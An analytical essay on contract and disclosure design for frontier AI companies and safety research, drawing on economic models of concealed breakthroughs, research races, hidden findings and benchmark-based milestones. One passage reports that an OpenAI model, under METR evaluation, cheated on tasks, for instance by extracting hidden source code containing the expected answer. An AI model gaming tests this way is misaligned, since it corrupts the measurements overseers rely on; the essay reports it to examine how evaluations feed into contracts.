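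Compensating the company with money is better still if the public values the inspector's control more than the company values its freedom. With v₁ at 2, money has no advantage, because each year under the inspector gains the public $1 billion and costs the company $1 billion. With v₁ at 4, the public gains $3 billion a year. If a dollar of public money costs the regulator no more than a dollar, she should pay the $2.3 billion and bring in the inspector at once. An extra day before the deadline now costs her a day's compensation instead of a day of the larger public benefit, so the best deadline returns from 2.1 years to 5.

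Many regulators would struggle to pay an AI company billions of dollars for admitting that it needs an inspector. A cloud partner or investor could reward that admission more easily by offering better terms on an existing deal.

If the regulator could fine a silent company without limit, she could get it to disclose without paying it. The conflict of interest in the model therefore depends on the company having some limited liability before it discloses.

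### When freedom should shrink gradually

A sudden deadline suits an old frontier that is a straight line, where every bit of the company's freedom is worth the same to the public. If some uses of a model bring the public very little, however, the regulator would lose almost nothing by removing the first tenth of the company's freedom, but more with each further tenth. The old frontier is then curved, and Curello and Sinander find that a silent company's freedom should decline from u₀ towards u*, usually gradually. It should fall faster at times when the breakthrough is more likely to arrive, and more slowly where the old frontier is more sharply curved.

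They solve one case exactly, in which both frontiers are parabolas and the breakthrough arrives at a constant rate λ. A silent company's freedom at date t is then

u* + (u₀ − u*)e^(−λkt),

where k depends on the curvature of the frontiers and on how r compares with λ. Suppose that r and λ are both 0.2 and that full freedom is again 1. Once the tool exists, the regulator would ideally leave the company 0.5. If the new frontier is four times as curved as the old one, k is 1 and u* is one third.

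| Years of silence | Freedom while silent | Freedom kept after disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

The company keeps 0.5 on average over all the dates when the tool might arrive, as the regulator would like. But it keeps more than that if it finds the tool in the first three and a half years, and less if it finds it later. After a late disclosure, both sides would be better off if the regulator gave the company more freedom. She can't promise to do so, because a company that found the tool early would then wait to disclose it.

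### Can the company prove what it has found?

In the model, a company can prove that it has the tool if and only if it does. Curello and Sinander argue that proof is unnecessary if the principal can see her own benefits as they arrive. She can test a claim by briefly switching to the new technology, and if the benefits don't appear, she knows the claim was false.

That works for a cleaner production method, because anyone can measure the emissions. It works less well for a tool that detects deception. If the inspector runs the tool for a month and it raises no alarm, the models may be honest or the tool may be useless. The reward only equals what a company would get by staying silent, so a company with no tool would neither gain nor lose by claiming to have one. But if it made that claim, the regulator would hand the model to an inspector who couldn't run it safely.

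The company may also know more than the regulator about how good its breakthrough is. The model allows for uncertainty about the new frontier, but only if the company knows no more about it than the regulator does. A company with two new AI systems could collect the reward for the weaker one and keep the stronger one hidden.

### Using a breakthrough in private

Curello and Sinander name two assumptions that matter economically: that there is a conflict of interest, and that the agent cannot use the breakthrough without the principal's knowledge. A worker can't secretly start an ordinary job, because the state sees the tax records, but an AI company can secretly run a new model on its own servers for months and use it to write code, generate training data and design the next model.

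If the company benefits from using a new capability privately, the regulator must leave it much more in return for disclosure. In the example with the five-year deadline, suppose private use is worth an extra 0.5 to the company each year and disclosure would end it. If the deadline also ends private use, disclosure after two years must leave the company 0.68 instead of 0.45. If the regulator can only take away the company's public products, private use continues after the deadline and the figure rises to 0.95, almost everything the company had before. In that case, if private use were worth more than about 0.55 a year, even permanent full freedom would not be enough.

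Seeing what happens inside the company would help the regulator. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions about models that do sensitive work inside AI companies, such as AI research, evaluating other models or maintaining the company's computing systems. The list also covers models that the public can use, because a released model may do equally sensitive work inside the company.

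Their questions cover what the models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards it has, and its internal rules, including which employees have access. Several bear directly on concealed breakthroughs: how far the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, how the internal models score on tests relevant to automating AI research, and what share of the computing power used to run models inside the company goes to them. Charnock and colleagues note that a shift of computing power and staff towards internal use can indicate how quickly a company is automating its research. A company's use of computing power might therefore reveal a new capability it hasn't disclosed.

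For companies that won't answer everything, they give priority to four questions:

- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for in its models, and what will it do if it sees any?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models in important areas?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the company's systems for training its most advanced models does a human expert review, and how?

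Under one proposal, an AI company would issue a new report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of its models changed significantly. The fixed schedule matters because a company that had to report only significant changes would decide for itself what was significant. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details in confidence.

AI companies already disclose some of this. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that it used its Mythos model widely within the company during the later stages of the model's development. Before that wide use, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test whether the model behaved as intended. It also published test results before releasing the model, including a large jump in its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and reported that staff using the preview version were on average four times as productive. OpenAI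 has said that its researchers used its coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex, and has described how it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misbehaviour.

These examples show that companies can reveal quite a lot without obvious harm to themselves. But each company chose what to reveal and when, and some of the news, such as a fourfold gain in productivity, was good for investors. We can therefore learn little from them about what a company would do with a breakthrough that might bring restrictions.

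Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would find the reports hard to verify and that a company could understate its models' risks. They still think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published safety commitments give regulators a written record to use if a claim turns out to be false. This seems too optimistic. In Curello and Sinander's model, the incentive to conceal is as large as the freedom the company would lose, and a written record reduces that incentive only if someone is likely to discover the truth. Confidential reporting makes disclosure less damaging by protecting the company's reputation and trade secrets, but the company still gets nothing in return for the restrictions that follow from its report.

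### What a rival changes

So far the company has had to consider only the regulator. A rival can make concealment more or less attractive, depending on what the rival would do if it learned of the breakthrough.

If the rival would copy the breakthrough, the company has more reason to hide it. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, study firms that can either develop a product with their existing technology or first look for a faster one. They find that firms are less likely to disclose an intermediate discovery if the reward for winning the race is very large, or if firms have strong prior-use rights, which let them go on using an invention that someone else later patents. *Preemption Games with Private Information* models patent races in which firms keep their progress secret, and finds that strengthening patent rights need not lead to more disclosure.

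The timing of a discovery matters too. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2016) models two firms that must solve a problem, which may be impossible, before they can develop a final product. The first firm to disclose a solution gets a reward, but its rival can then use the solution to compete for the final product. If both firms have solved the problem by the time one discloses, they share the reward.

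In this model, a firm that succeeds early discloses at once, because its rival may soon find the solution too. As time passes without news, both firms become more pessimistic, and a firm that has found nothing eventually gives up. A firm that succeeds shortly before that point keeps quiet and hopes its rival will leave, since disclosure would show the rival that the problem is solvable and give it the answer. A firm that is silent late in the race may therefore have either failed or succeeded. This result depends on rivals that may abandon the problem, which probably describes small laboratories better than the largest AI companies.

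A developer can also have reason to disclose a breakthrough if doing so might drive out a rival. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, finds that a leading innovator sometimes reveals its results even though they help its rival, because doing so shows its commitment to the project and may persuade the rival to give up. An AI company might announce an impressive internal model for the same reason. A regulator would then learn about the model, but the company might not be as open about a result that made it look weaker or more dangerous.

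Rivals have a different reason to want openness if they all fear the same disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They can avoid the risk by pacing, which means developing no faster than safety research advances. But each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys a model. A firm that breaks the arrangement can therefore race in secret throughout the lag and build a lead that its rival can never close.

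Suppose, for illustration, that a year of development at full speed raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, that both firms discount the future at 30% a year, and that safety research advances at half of full speed. The risk of disaster is zero while the firms are pacing and constant once either gets ahead of safety research. If that risk is below 5% a year, the firms race however quickly they learn about each other's progress. At 6%, they can sustain pacing only if they learn about it within about ten and a half months. This limit rises to 2.7 years at 7.5% and about six years at 9%. At 10% or more, they can sustain pacing whatever the lag.

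In the middle of this range, both firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for example by letting an outside evaluator watch it. They have to commit before either has a secret lead, because a firm that already has one would no longer want to reveal it. Openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, since Fudenberg and Koh also find an equilibrium, whatever the lag, in which both firms race because each expects the other to.

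Charnock and colleagues worry that if a company publicly revealed a large shift of computing power to internal research, its competitors might speed up their own research. Telling only the regulator avoids that risk, so the company loses less by disclosing. But rivals then can't use the report to check that the company is keeping to an agreed pace, unless the regulator at least tells them whether it is.

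Somewhat faster disclosure between rivals can make restraint harder. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two firms that can permanently stop development but learn of each other's decision only after a delay. Neither firm knows whether its rival is a type that would never stop. If the delay is long, a firm that stops may wait a long time for its rival to follow, so both may race forever. A shorter delay reduces what a firm loses by stopping first, but also what it loses by continuing until its rival has stopped. When the firms trust each other only moderately, a modest reduction in the delay can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, and a larger reduction can restore it.

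## Setbacks, learning and contracts that ignore reports

The funder's projects so far would all have succeeded if she had paid for long enough, and the company never lost progress. Neither assumption is safe for research on detecting deception. Language models may have no reliable internal sign of deception, in which case the company could search for years and find nothing. Or the company may build most of a tool and then discover a flaw that forces it to start over.

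### Losing confidence in a project

Suppose both sides believe there is a 75% chance that the company's approach is promising. A year of work has a 50% chance of producing the tool if the approach is promising and a 10% chance if it isn't. Only a promising approach can also yield a finding, such as an experiment that convinces the company's scientists that the approach is sound, and the chance of that is 10% each year. These numbers come from an example in Li's *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026), with his periods read as years and his amounts as millions of dollars.

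A year with neither a tool nor a finding has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, if the approach is promising, and 90% if it isn't. That makes such a year twice as likely if the approach is unpromising, so by Bayes' rule it halves the odds that the approach is promising. The odds start at 3 to 1 (a probability of 75%) and fall to 1.5 to 1 (60%) after one year and 0.75 to 1 (43%) after two, although nothing has gone visibly wrong.

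A year of work costs $1 million and the tool is worth $8 million. Work on a promising approach returns an average of $4 million a year, and work on an unpromising one only $0.8 million. A funder who could do the research herself would stop after six years without news, when the chance that the approach is promising has fallen below 5%. If she had a finding by then, she would continue until she succeeded.

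When she hires a company, learning gives it a new reason to be idle. In Li's model the company bears the cost of its own work and gets a bonus if it succeeds. Its chance of success in the first year is 40%, so a bonus of $2.5 million would just cover its costs. After a year of work without news the chance is 34%, so the second year's bonus would have to be $2.94 million. But a company that secretly did nothing in the first year has learned nothing, so it still puts its chance at 40%, and the second year's bonus would leave it $180,000 ahead on average.

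To prevent this, the funder must offer a larger bonus in the first year. If she can see any findings herself and wants three years of research, she must offer $3.68 million in each year, the amount needed to cover the company's costs in the third. Adding a fourth year would raise the bonus in all four to $4.78 million. The company's expected gain would more than double, from $0.62 million to $1.37 million, while the extra year would add only $0.19 million to the project's value. So she stops after three years instead of six, and abandons 9% of promising projects instead of fewer than 1%.

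Bergemann and Hege (1997), in *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard and Learning*, studied the same difficulty in start-ups. An entrepreneur who controls the investor's money also controls how fast they both learn whether the venture is any good. Bergemann and Hege found that the best contract gives the entrepreneur a share of the venture that changes over time, and that keeping him honest can cost so much that the venture ends too early.

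In *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) added hidden ability to hidden effort and private learning. In their example, Netflix hires a firm to make its film recommendations 10% more accurate. Nobody knows at first whether the target can be reached in the time available, and the firm knows more than Netflix about its own strengths. Halac and colleagues found that in general only the combination of all three problems prevents an efficient outcome.

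Selling the project to the company removes the problem of motivating effort, if the company has enough money. In Li's example, a company with $4.2 million could buy the project at the start for its full expected value, and would then do all six years of research for its own benefit. A funder who did not know how capable the company was would not know what price to ask. Li instead assumes that both sides know how productive the company is, but that it has limited liability, which makes a sale impossible.

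### A finding that the company can hide

Now suppose that only the company sees the finding. It could hide a finding it has or claim one it doesn't have.

If the funder could see findings, she would offer a bonus of $3.68 million before a finding and $2 million after it. The lower bonus would cover the company's costs because a company that knows its approach is promising has an even chance of success each year. This contract fails when the finding is private, because a company that obtains it in the first year can say nothing and work for the higher bonus in the second and third years, which is worth $1.26 million to it.

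In Li's model, the funder can use almost any terms to prevent this, including wages, severance, a lump sum for reporting a finding, and bonuses that depend on the date of the report. Li proves that she can do no better than publishing one schedule of bonuses at the start and asking no questions.

| Year | Chance that the approach is promising, without news | Chance of success that year, without a finding | Bonus before a finding, if the funder can see findings | Bonus in Li's schedule |
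|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | 3.68 | 3.57 |
| 2 | 60% | 34% | 3.68 | 3.61 |
| 3 | 43% | 27% | 3.68 | 3.68 |
| 4 | 27% | 21% | Research has ended | 2.00 |

The bonus stays at $2 million from the fourth year on. A company without a finding then expects to earn $0.42 million from a year's work that costs it $1 million, so it gives up. A company with a finding breaks even and, by the usual convention, keeps working until it succeeds. The finding determines how long the work lasts, but the company doesn't need to report it to the funder.

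### Why deterring concealment makes reports worthless

A company will report a finding only if reporting pays at least as well as hiding it. This sets the minimum the funder must pay after a report, and Li shows that the funder never gains by paying more.

The funder can reward work by paying for success or by making a finding more valuable. Both motivate an honest company, but a reward for findings is especially attractive to companies that misbehave. A company that idled in the first year is more optimistic than it should be, so it expects more findings for each success, because successes can come from either kind of approach but findings only from a promising one. A company that has hidden a finding is even more certain of collecting the reward, since it only has to reveal the finding before it succeeds. The funder therefore shifts money from findings to successes until a company with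 a finding is indifferent between reporting and hiding it.

At that point, a company that reports a finding must get exactly what it would have got by staying silent, which is the chance to earn the remaining bonuses. Every company with a finding knows that its approach is promising, so at any given date they all value those bonuses equally, regardless of when they made the finding. The funder can therefore give each company the right amount by leaving the bonuses unchanged after a report, so the report has no effect.

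Curello and Sinander also found that disclosure and silence should be worth the same to the company. Their regulator still needs the disclosure, because she can't send in the inspector until she knows the tool exists. Li's funder has no comparable decision to make.

This argument doesn't depend on false claims. A company that claimed a finding it didn't have would gain only the $2 million bonus, which would not cover its costs. Li proves that the same schedule remains optimal even if findings come with proof that nobody can fake, because a company can still hide the proof. In this model, a funder gains nothing by paying experts to check claimed findings if she has no way to discover hidden ones.

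The funder would also gain little from discovering hidden findings, at least in Li's examples. With the numbers above, seeing every finding would raise her expected gain of $3.34 million by about $2,000. In a second example, hidden findings lead her to shorten the research from six periods to five. Her expected gain falls by only about a tenth of one per cent, but the company's falls by 40%. Li chose these examples to show how the contract works, so we can't infer from them how much hidden findings cost real funders.

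Some equally good contracts use reports. They give the company the same expected gain in a different form, so the published schedule would be better if reporting had even a small cost. Green and Taylor choose between equally good contracts by the same rule, but their contract still requires up to two reports.

### Why the bonus rises and then falls

In Green and Taylor's one-breakthrough project, the reward for success falls as the deadline approaches, whereas in Li's schedule it rises throughout the research stage, even though neither side is impatient in Li's example.

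The reason is that a finding is worth more to the company if it comes early. A finding at the end of the first year is worth $1.23 million, because the company can then work for two more years with an even chance of a bonus that was large enough to motivate a company with much worse prospects. A finding at the end of the second year is worth $0.84 million, and one at the end of the third is worth nothing, because the bonus is about to drop. In the first year, the company therefore works partly in the hope of a finding, so the funder can offer a smaller bonus for success than in the third year, when the bonus is the only reason to work.

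A greater chance of a finding would help a funder who did the research herself, but it can hurt both sides of a contract. In another of Li's examples, the chance of a finding in each period rises from 35% to 40%. Working for a period without a finding is then more discouraging, so a company preserves more of its optimism by idling. The funder has to pay more to keep it working, and she cuts the research stage from three periods to two. Her expected gain falls slightly, and the company's falls by more than two thirds.

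A rising bonus would also fail if the company could hide a finished tool, because the company would wait until the third year to reveal it. Li finds that the bonus should never rise in that case. With the numbers in the table and three years of research, the funder would offer about $3.56 million every year, including the years after research has ended.

Li compares his contract with the practice of the US National Institutes of Health, which generally fixes the amount for each year of a grant at the start and uses annual reports to decide whether to continue, not how much to pay. The resemblance is partial, because the Institutes pay for research whether or not it succeeds, whereas Li's funder pays only for success and needs no reports. He also cites a 1997 survey in which 19.8% of life-science faculty had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in three years. This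 suggests that scientists hold back findings, though they can still tell a funder about results they have not yet published.

### Projects that can go backwards

In Li's model the company's goal may be unattainable, whereas in the model of Feng and colleagues everyone knows that it can be reached. The company finishes the project once it has worked for a fixed time, X, without a setback. Setbacks, which only the company sees, arrive at random at a rate λ while it works, and each one sends it back to the beginning.

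As in Green and Taylor's model, the funder pays the running costs and the company gains φ a year if it diverts the money. A company that has wasted three months can invent a setback to explain why it has nothing to show. After a real setback, it can also keep quiet, divert money for as long as it could plausibly be making progress, and then report a larger setback than the one it had. Feng and colleagues prove that a contract just strong enough to remove the second temptation also removes the first.

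Their contract gives the company a time budget. Suppose the company reports a setback and now needs X years to finish. If at least X years remain, the clock keeps running. If only B years remain, and B is less than X, the funder draws lots. She resets the clock to X with probability B/X and otherwise cancels the project without compensation. For example, a company that needs a year and has six months left has an equal chance of getting a full year or nothing.

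The lottery does better than a fixed deadline or a payment for admitting the setback, for the same reasons as in Green and Taylor's project. Here too, the funder can pay for the early period without asking for reports. She needs them only once a setback would leave too little time to finish.

A company that finishes with B years left on the clock receives

φB + φ(e^(λX) − 1)/λ.

The first term is a bonus for finishing early. The second is a fixed fee, just large enough to get a company with no progress to start work. Since the funder also covers the running costs, Feng and colleagues compare the arrangement to a cost-plus-award-fee contract, which the US government uses.

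Suppose the tool needs one uninterrupted year, setbacks come once a year on average, the project costs $1 million a year, the tool is worth $6 million and φ is $0.5 million. The best budget is then 2.30 years. A company that avoids setbacks finishes after one year and receives a fixed fee of $0.86 million and a bonus of $0.65 million. Overall, the company delivers the tool 88% of the time, and the funder expects to gain $2.63 million.

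Because she can extend the project repeatedly, it may run far over schedule and still be cancelled. Feng and colleagues cite the case-management software that the FBI ordered from the contractor SAIC and cancelled in 2005 after spending $170 million. Robert Mueller, then the FBI's director, partly blamed the cost-plus-award-fee contract. The model shows that a project can overrun and be cancelled even under a well-designed contract, but it does not show that the FBI's contract was well designed. Under the US rules, officials set the award by judging the contractor's performance, while in the model it depends only on the time left.

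### More time when the funder can't commit

As with random cancellation in Green and Taylor's contract, the funder would rather not carry out her threat if the company is going to work. But if she always extends, the company can report setbacks forever and never work.

Feng and colleagues work out what happens if neither side can prove to a court that it drew lots fairly. The funder will cancel some projects and extend others only if both choices are worth the same to her, so an extension has to be worth nothing to her on average. That happens if the company sometimes diverts the money. In our example, a company that receives an extension would have to do so for the whole year 56% of the time.

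This makes the project less valuable to the funder, but she allows it at least as much time as she would if she could commit. In our example, the best budget rises from 2.30 to 2.77 years. A longer budget makes the company more likely to finish before she has to make a threat that she can't bind herself to carry out. Her expected gain falls from $2.63 million to $2.41 million, and the company's rises from $1.15 million to $1.39 million. The company therefore benefits when the funder can't commit, which is relevant when a developer asks for flexible terms.

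### When reports help

In Green and Taylor's model, the funder needs reports from the soft deadline onwards. In the model of Feng and colleagues, the funder needs them after late setbacks, and in Li's model the funder never needs them. The three models differ in several ways at once.

| | Green and Taylor | Feng and colleagues | Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the goal worth pursuing until the company succeeds? | Yes | Yes | Only if the approach is promising |
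| What can the company hide? | The first of two necessary steps | A loss of progress | Evidence that the approach is promising |
| What would a funder who saw everything do? | Continue until success | Continue until success | Stop after long enough without good news |
| Who bears the cost of the work? | The funder | The funder | The company |
| What does an idle company gain? | Diverted money | Diverted money | Nothing beyond the cost it saves |
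| What do reports decide? | Which projects risk cancellation | Whether a late setback risks cancellation | Nothing |

Reports matter least in Li's model (the third row), though we might expect them to matter most there. In that model, a funder who saw everything would use the hidden information to decide whether to stop, whereas in the first two models she would continue regardless.

The fourth and fifth rows show why. In Green and Taylor's model, a company with no progress won't leave voluntarily, because it can divert the funding. The funder therefore has to threaten it with cancellation, and she needs reports to avoid making the same threat to a company that is halfway done. In Li's model, a company that doesn't work gains nothing by staying in the project. Once the bonus falls to $2 million, a company without a finding leaves voluntarily and a company with one stays. The funder doesn't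 need to know which companies have a finding, because each does what she would have told it to do.

The same difference appears when the private news is bad. Li considers a company that may discover that its approach is too unpromising to justify the cost of further work. If such discoveries are common enough that silence is encouraging, the funder can simply pay for success. A company that learns the bad news stops working because the bonus no longer covers its costs, so the funder loses nothing if it keeps the news secret. Feng and colleagues consider setbacks that may turn out to be dead ends. Their funder is paying the running costs, so a company that hits a dead end would rather keep quiet and divert the money. To get the company to report the dead end, she has to pay it φ for each year left in its budget. If φ is $0.5 million and one year is left, she pays $0.5 million.

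The science of a safety research programme of unknown feasibility resembles that in Li's case. The researchers learn by trying whether the method can work, and they use an early result mainly to decide whether to go on. Li finds that when an unpromising approach has no chance of success, the funder loses nothing if the researchers hide their findings. His result relies on findings being conclusive, and an encouraging experiment on one language model may be only weak evidence about the next. A published schedule is still close to the best contract when a finding is almost conclusive, but Li has no general answer for weaker evidence.

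Such a programme is usually financed more like the other two cases, though, and whether reports are useful depends on the financing. A grant pays for salaries and computing time during the work, so a team that has privately lost hope still has a reason to continue. Its funder should ask for reports and be willing to pay for bad news. If a developer instead covers its own costs and competes for a prize, the funder can announce what she will pay for a working method at each date and let the developer decide when to give up.

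## Writing a milestone that a contract can use

In the models so far, the stages of the project were given, and everyone agreed on what counted as a finished tool. A funder who writes a real contract has to decide where to divide the project, what the company must show at each point, and how to measure it.

### Where to divide the project

Suppose the company can build its detector in two ways. It can attempt the whole tool at once, which takes a year on average, or it can find the pattern first and then build the tool, with each step taking six months on average. Both ways cost $1 billion a year, so a funder who did the work herself would be indifferent between them.

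In the model in Kim and Taylor (2025), *Execution vs. Training under Endogenous Deadlines*, a funder hires a company to complete two steps, and the first ends in something a court can verify, such as a working prototype. A company that has the prototype must have been working, so the funder can safely give it more time. Requiring two steps is a drawback near the deadline, when a company is more likely to make one breakthrough than two.

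If the tool is worth $6 billion and diversion is worth $0.5 billion a year to the company, the funder expects $3.35 billion from the single attempt and $3.77 billion from the two-step route with a verifiable milestone. If only the company can see the pattern, she can use a soft deadline and expects $3.56 billion. Dividing the project therefore helps her even when she has to rely on the company's report of the first step. A verifiable milestone adds about $210 million, so she should spend no more than that on making the pattern provable.

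Milestones suit valuable projects best. With these costs, Kim and Taylor's results imply that the company should take the two-step route throughout if the tool is worth more than $2.39 billion. Between $1.65 billion and $2.39 billion, it should look for the pattern first, but switch to the single attempt if it has found nothing as the deadline approaches. Between $1.5 billion and $1.65 billion, it should go straight to the single attempt, without a milestone, and below $1.5 billion it should not fund the project.

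Dividing a project can also slow it down. *Managing a Project by Splitting it into Pieces* (Kim, 2025) mentions earlier research suggesting that too many small tasks make a project rigid. In the $6 billion example, the funder does better with the milestone unless the two-step route takes more than about a fifth longer than the single attempt. Kim and Taylor find that if the loss of speed is large, only very valuable projects should have a milestone, and only in the middle. The company starts with the faster single attempt, turns to the milestone if that hasn't worked, and returns to the single attempt when time is short.

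The two steps needn't be equally hard. In the earlier two-year project, where each step took a year on average and only the company saw the pattern, the funder expected $1.64 billion. If the first step takes nineteen months on average and the second takes five, she expects $1.70 billion. In the reverse order she expects $1.61 billion, about the same as if she hadn't divided the project at all. Green and Taylor explain that their contract gives the company more time for the first step than for the second, because a long period after a "yes" would tempt a company that hasn't finished the first step to say it has. So the funder does better when most of the difficulty is in the first step. But if almost all of the difficulty is in the first step, the second is trivial and the project is back to having one stage.

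This is a reason to set the detector's milestone fairly late. The company might have to confirm the pattern on several models before the milestone counts as met, so that most of the remaining work is engineering.

A milestone may also show whether the project is good. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* (Wolf, 2018) models a two-stage project. A good project tends to pass the first stage sooner than a bad one, and a bad one never passes the second. A late success makes the funder pessimistic, so she has to offer a larger bonus for the second stage. A company that secretly idled at first would benefit from that larger bonus, because it knows that its lateness is not a bad sign about the project. To discourage idling, the funder has to reward early success more generously. In Wolf's best contract, a company that succeeds early gets a longer deadline for the second stage, and one that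 succeeds later gets more of its reward in cash. Wolf's numerical examples suggest that such milestones are most useful when a project initially looks unlikely to succeed.

### Making reports cost something

Green and Taylor also find that the funder gains if a report costs the company a little. Suppose that documenting the pattern takes $10 million worth of the company's effort, whether or not the pattern exists. Lying then becomes worth $10 million less to the company, so the funder can add about a week to the period after a "yes" without encouraging lies, which helps honest companies finish the tool.

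The funder has to compensate honest companies for the effort of reporting, but only those that report. In the example with the soft deadline after 1.90 years, only about 37% of them do, mostly because the others have already finished the tool, whereas a liar always has to make the effort. The benefit disappears if the report takes too much effort, and the funder would do worse by requiring formal documents for every discovery from the first day than by requiring none. She also doesn't gain from work that falls on her, such as the time her own scientists spend reading.

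### When the company writes the reporting rule

A developer that many investors want to fund may be able to choose what it reports. In *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022), a company commits at the start to a rule for disclosing its progress, and the investor decides from day to day whether to keep paying. The project has two stages and loses its value on a fixed date, for instance because a rival's product will arrive then. The company wants the funding to continue for as long as possible.

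Suppose each stage takes a year on average, the work costs $1 billion a year, and the rival's product is two years away. Senkov's conditions then give the following rules.

| Value of the finished tool | What the company offers to disclose |
|---|---|
| Above $3.7 billion | Nothing |
| $2.5 billion to $3.7 billion | That the tool is finished, usually after a delay |
| $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion | That the tool is finished, at once, and whether it has the pattern by a stated date |
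| Below $2.2 billion | Nothing, because no disclosure would persuade the investor to start |

The company offers an interim deadline only if it can't get funding otherwise, because that deadline is the one promise that might cut the funding short. An investor who could see all the company's progress would stop paying for a $3 billion tool after sixteen months if the company still had no pattern, but the company's own rule for the same tool has no such deadline.

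Senkov's example is PsiQuantum, a start-up that told potential investors it hoped to have a commercially viable quantum computer within five years, and raised more than $200 million in 2019. In his model, a promise with only a final date suggests an attractive project but leaves the investor paying for longer than they would like. An investor with any bargaining power should ask for an interim date.

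### Paying for what can be measured

Wherever the milestones fall, payment depends on some measure of success that will leave something out. In a 1991 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, an agent divides its effort between several tasks, some of which the principal can measure better than others. If an hour of work is equally burdensome on every task, the agent puts all its effort into the one that pays most for an extra hour.

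Suppose ten of the company's researchers can each work on either raising the detector's score on a named test or checking whether it works on unfamiliar models. The tool's value to the funder, in millions of dollars, is the number of researchers on the first task multiplied by the number on the second. With a fixed grant, the researchers split evenly because they want the tool to be good, and it is worth $25 million to her. If she adds a bonus for the test score alone, all ten work on the score and the tool is worth nothing to her.

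Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a principal who needs both tasks done may do best to offer a weak bonus for the measurable one, or none at all. She can also give the two tasks to different people, so that a bonus for one doesn't draw effort away from the other. In our example, she could pay the company for the score and pay another team a fixed fee to try the tool on unfamiliar models.

### Capability scores as triggers

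Capabilities look easier to write into a contract because outside organisations publish scores, but a score can depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that people can solve without instructions. ARC Prize published both scores on the same day.

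The standard harness is the same for every developer, and it carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. When evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, METR (2026) detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated such attempts.

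Suppose that one contract had promised a payment at 90% on ARC-AGI-3, and another at a time horizon of 24 hours.

| Trigger | Method | Result | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness | 62.7% | No |
| 90% on ARC-AGI-3 | Harness with OpenAI's features | 99.9% | Yes |
| 24-hour time horizon | Cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | No |
| 24-hour time horizon | METR discards attempts with cheating | 71 hours | Yes |
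| 24-hour time horizon | Cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours | Yes |

Under the first contract, the choice of harness would have determined whether Astra met the milestone. Astra scored below 90% with the standard harness at every reasoning setting OpenAI offered, but it scored 96.7% with the other harness even with reasoning set to "none".

Naming the harness would settle that dispute, but the second contract would need more than a rule on how to count cheating. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure and gives 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours, so the true figure could be on either side of the 24-hour trigger. When METR discards the attempts with cheating, the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so METR has very few tasks that could show whether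 a model has reached 24 hours. METR considers none of its three figures robust.

Developers can make a reasonable case for the method that favours them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the settings OpenAI uses in its own products. It is fair to use those settings if a customer wants to know how well the product works. If an investor wants to compare developers, the common harness is better. A regulator who restricts dangerous capabilities should use whichever method produces the highest score, since people who misuse the model won't limit themselves to the common harness.

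The method matters even more for a contract that pays for improvement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. That comparison suggests a gain of 92 points, but the gain is 55 points when both models use the standard harness.

A long contract may also outlast its test. Stanford HAI (2026) finds that tests meant to challenge AI models for years now become too easy within months. Artificial Analysis (2026) combines several tests into an index of AI models. On 4 September 2026, it dropped a science test that had become too easy and gave more weight to questions it keeps private. Three days later, it revised the index again. A contract that ties payment to a score on such an index has to name the version and pay someone to keep running it. It should also say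 what happens if the questions leak.

### Milestones that developers define themselves

A developer can avoid these disputes by setting its own goal, but then it also decides when it has met that goal. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 (TechRadar, *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*). *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, March 2026) described the goal as an "autonomous" intern for tasks that would take a person a few days.

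OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached the goal, "according to our measurements". It used "intern" to mean a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The earlier descriptions hadn't said how much direction was allowed, so we can't tell whether OpenAI had relaxed the goal, and neither could a funder who had promised to pay for reaching it.

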